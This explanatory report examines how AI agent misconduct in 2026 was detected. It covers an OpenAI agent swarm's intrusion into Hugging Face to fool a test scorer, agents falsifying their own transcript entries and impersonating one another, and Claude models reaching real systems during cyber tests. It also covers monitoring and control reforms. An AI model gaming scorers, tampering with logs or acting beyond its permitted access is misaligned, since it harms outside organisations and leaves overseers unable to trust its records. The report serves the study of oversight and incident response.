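Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without help from OpenAI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted through the company's security telemetry, the data its systems routinely send to its security team, and several signals together revealed the compromise. By 16 July, the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and could describe how the attacker had moved through its systems, but it still didn't know which model was behind the agents.

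Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. With the model's help, it did in hours what it says would usually take days.

A fuller technical timeline followed, which Willison (2026) linked to on 28 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its account of the evidence. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters and dated them from 9 to 13 July. The reconstruction combined two sources:

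- While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside computing environment that the agents had taken over and used as a base. These logs let investigators identify shell commands and submissions to the test.
- Hugging Face's own logs came from its data-processing machines and its API. Investigators correlated the recovered actions with these entries.

Each source made up for a weakness in the other. The recovered logs came from a machine the agents controlled, so on their own they would have been questionable evidence. Hugging Face's logs were independent of the agents but could record only what reached its systems. The reconstruction starts two days before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers, so the recovered logs probably supplied most of the record of those two days.

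The total of 17,600 includes only recovered actions. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs and had no access to the agents' full transcripts at OpenAI. The technical timeline therefore refers to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

The logs also left the motive uncertain. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got them. Even people who have read the reasoning can disagree about what it shows. OpenAI had it too and still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

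### The match on 20 July

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. At that point, Hugging Face could describe the attack but not identify its source, and OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked an outside company.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found OpenAI's Artifactory host name and the same storage account.

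The host name was probably the strongest evidence among these matches. It named a service inside OpenAI's research environment, which was much harder to explain unless the traffic had come from there. Matching credentials were weaker evidence because several attackers can hold the same stolen credential, and the agents had found some of theirs exposed on the public internet. Together, the host name and the storage account connected the two sets of records without relying on an agent's description of itself.

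This was nine days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers. Both companies had useful records throughout that time but found the link only when they compared them.

### What outside investigators could learn

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. They used these records to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

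The message board was valuable evidence, although nobody had designed it as a log. It showed how agents divided up work and passed on discoveries, which no single transcript could show. But the agents chose the names on their messages, and some impersonated others, which eventually led agents to sign messages cryptographically. Because the names were unreliable, the investigators traced many messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

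They measured coverage the same way, by sampling 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were missing small parts, often because a container had reset, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity. This check couldn't measure communication outside the board. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory, and the investigators did not check that figure carefully.

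Other questions remained open because of what the records lacked or what OpenAI had agreed to provide:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators worked out approximate times themselves.
- They could not collect data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. They could only ask for more, although OpenAI did provide additional datasets.
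- They could not run the research model, so they could not test how it behaved in other circumstances.
- Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and the effectiveness of its safeguards. They therefore could not judge OpenAI's claim about its new monitor.

The investigators also could not fully explain why many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. They inferred from the timing that an outside process had probably ended the runs.

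There was too much evidence for a human team to read in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, at a cost of about $400,000 in API credits. It produced more than a thousand pages. The investigators found several errors in its output and expect that others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Using a different company's model would at least have avoided relying on a participant in the attack.

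This was less access than METR had called for. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed that outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder.

### Falsified entries in the transcripts

Some agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, which is the most troubling finding for anyone who relies on harness logs. In these entries, the recorded tool call or result did not match what had run. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

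OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if those logs are different from the one behind these transcripts, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they are. Until it does, an overseer shouldn't assume that the tool entries in such transcripts are reliable.

All the false entries the investigators found were small and fairly obvious tests. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out. The agents' recorded motive was to fool the automated scorer rather than a human reader, and the agents showed little interest in changing their reasoning. In one transcript, the reasoning confirms that the displayed output was false. An investigator could catch these agents by comparing their reasoning with the displayed output, but might not catch an agent that also controlled what it wrote in its reasoning.

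The agents could falsify entries because they had compromised part of the system that carried out their tool calls, which put the harness within their reach. Confirming what ran would require a record kept somewhere they did not control.

### Changes to both layers

OpenAI is changing its infrastructure and how it monitors agents. In the days after 20 July, it removed Artifactory from the research environment the agents had used. High-risk workloads may no longer reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service that some tasks need. They must run in virtual machines, with separate network restrictions on each sandbox and on the wider cluster. OpenAI is also adding sensors on host machines, tripwires, and alerts for attempts to bypass the restrictions.

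These changes make it less likely that one compromised service will open a route out. They should also produce more records that don't depend on the agent's transcript. But OpenAI does not mention giving each workload its own credential for shared services. Removing the shared Artifactory credential eliminated one source of confusion, but that alone doesn't show which agent made a request.

OpenAI has extended its reasoning monitor to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models. The company aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitor examines reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity, and is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour.

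OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm. In June, staff let the run continue even after they had confirmed much of what was happening. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

This is probably the reform most relevant to the June failure, but a monitor with many false alarms would constantly interrupt research, and staff might start to dismiss its warnings. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the new system, so it's unclear how easily staff can follow the rule.

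Hugging Face also changed its alerting after the intrusion spread over a weekend. It says a serious signal will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Anthropic's unread transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company examined 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents involving six runs. In each incident, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

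The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the internet was open to the models, and they reached it without having to break out of the environment.

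Anthropic already had evidence of the behaviour in the transcripts, but nobody had read them closely enough. Some of that evidence was months old, since the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It doesn't date each incident or state whether its own software or Irregular's wrote the transcripts.

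Anthropic could reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems flagged the package as suspicious and removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. But Anthropic identified its model's role only through the later review.

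Six runs were affected, about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them. Network logs would have been easier to search. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, so any successful connection to an outside address would have deserved attention, regardless of why the model made it.

The models' reasoning could also have misled a reader. In the PyPI case, Claude Mythos 5 first recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. In another case, a research model realised that its target was real and stopped. The reasoning explains these decisions well but is weak evidence of where the connections went. A network log could have settled this, and a simple connection test before the runs could have shown that the route was open.

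### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, reported a much higher rate, with 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran without its usual cyber safeguards, took two (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). The institute's summary refers to one challenge, but its technical paper, which Willison quotes, refers to two.

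The activity took place from 25 to 28 July. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. In one case, according to Scientific American, an agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer rejected it.

The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. If the containment ended the activity, the agents had been active for at most about four days before the discovery. The published counts come from the institute's investigation of the runs and don't show which log first revealed the problem.

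Unlike Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, and the agents did not break out of their sandboxes. A log of outside connections would therefore have contained permitted traffic as well as the 19 actions. A reviewer would have needed the content of the requests and the limits of the task to tell them apart. Reading transcripts was more practical than in Anthropic's case, because one run in twelve was affected. A random sample of 20 runs would have had about an 85% chance of including at least one affected run.

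The table compares how each organisation discovered the behaviour:

| Discovery | Record that revealed it | Who wrote the record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face detects the attack | Security telemetry | Hugging Face's own systems | About two days after agents first extracted production data |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | An infrastructure alert, then matching evidence from both investigations | OpenAI's monitoring tool and Hugging Face's systems, with files the agents had stored | Nine days after agents first extracted production data |
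| Anthropic finds three incidents | Transcripts of test runs | Anthropic does not state whose software wrote them | Up to about three months |
| The institute finds 19 actions | An investigation of the test runs; the published counts do not identify the first record | The counts do not identify the writer | At most about four days, if containment ended the activity |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the quicker of the two companies involved. Its telemetry covered the systems that the agents were damaging, and its staff had a direct reason to watch it. But this advantage depends on the victim having good monitoring, which the organisations in Anthropic's case apparently lacked.

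Outsiders learned about the agents' side of these events mainly because the companies chose to publish their findings. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that led the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, so the duty might still cover that model's smaller part in the attack.
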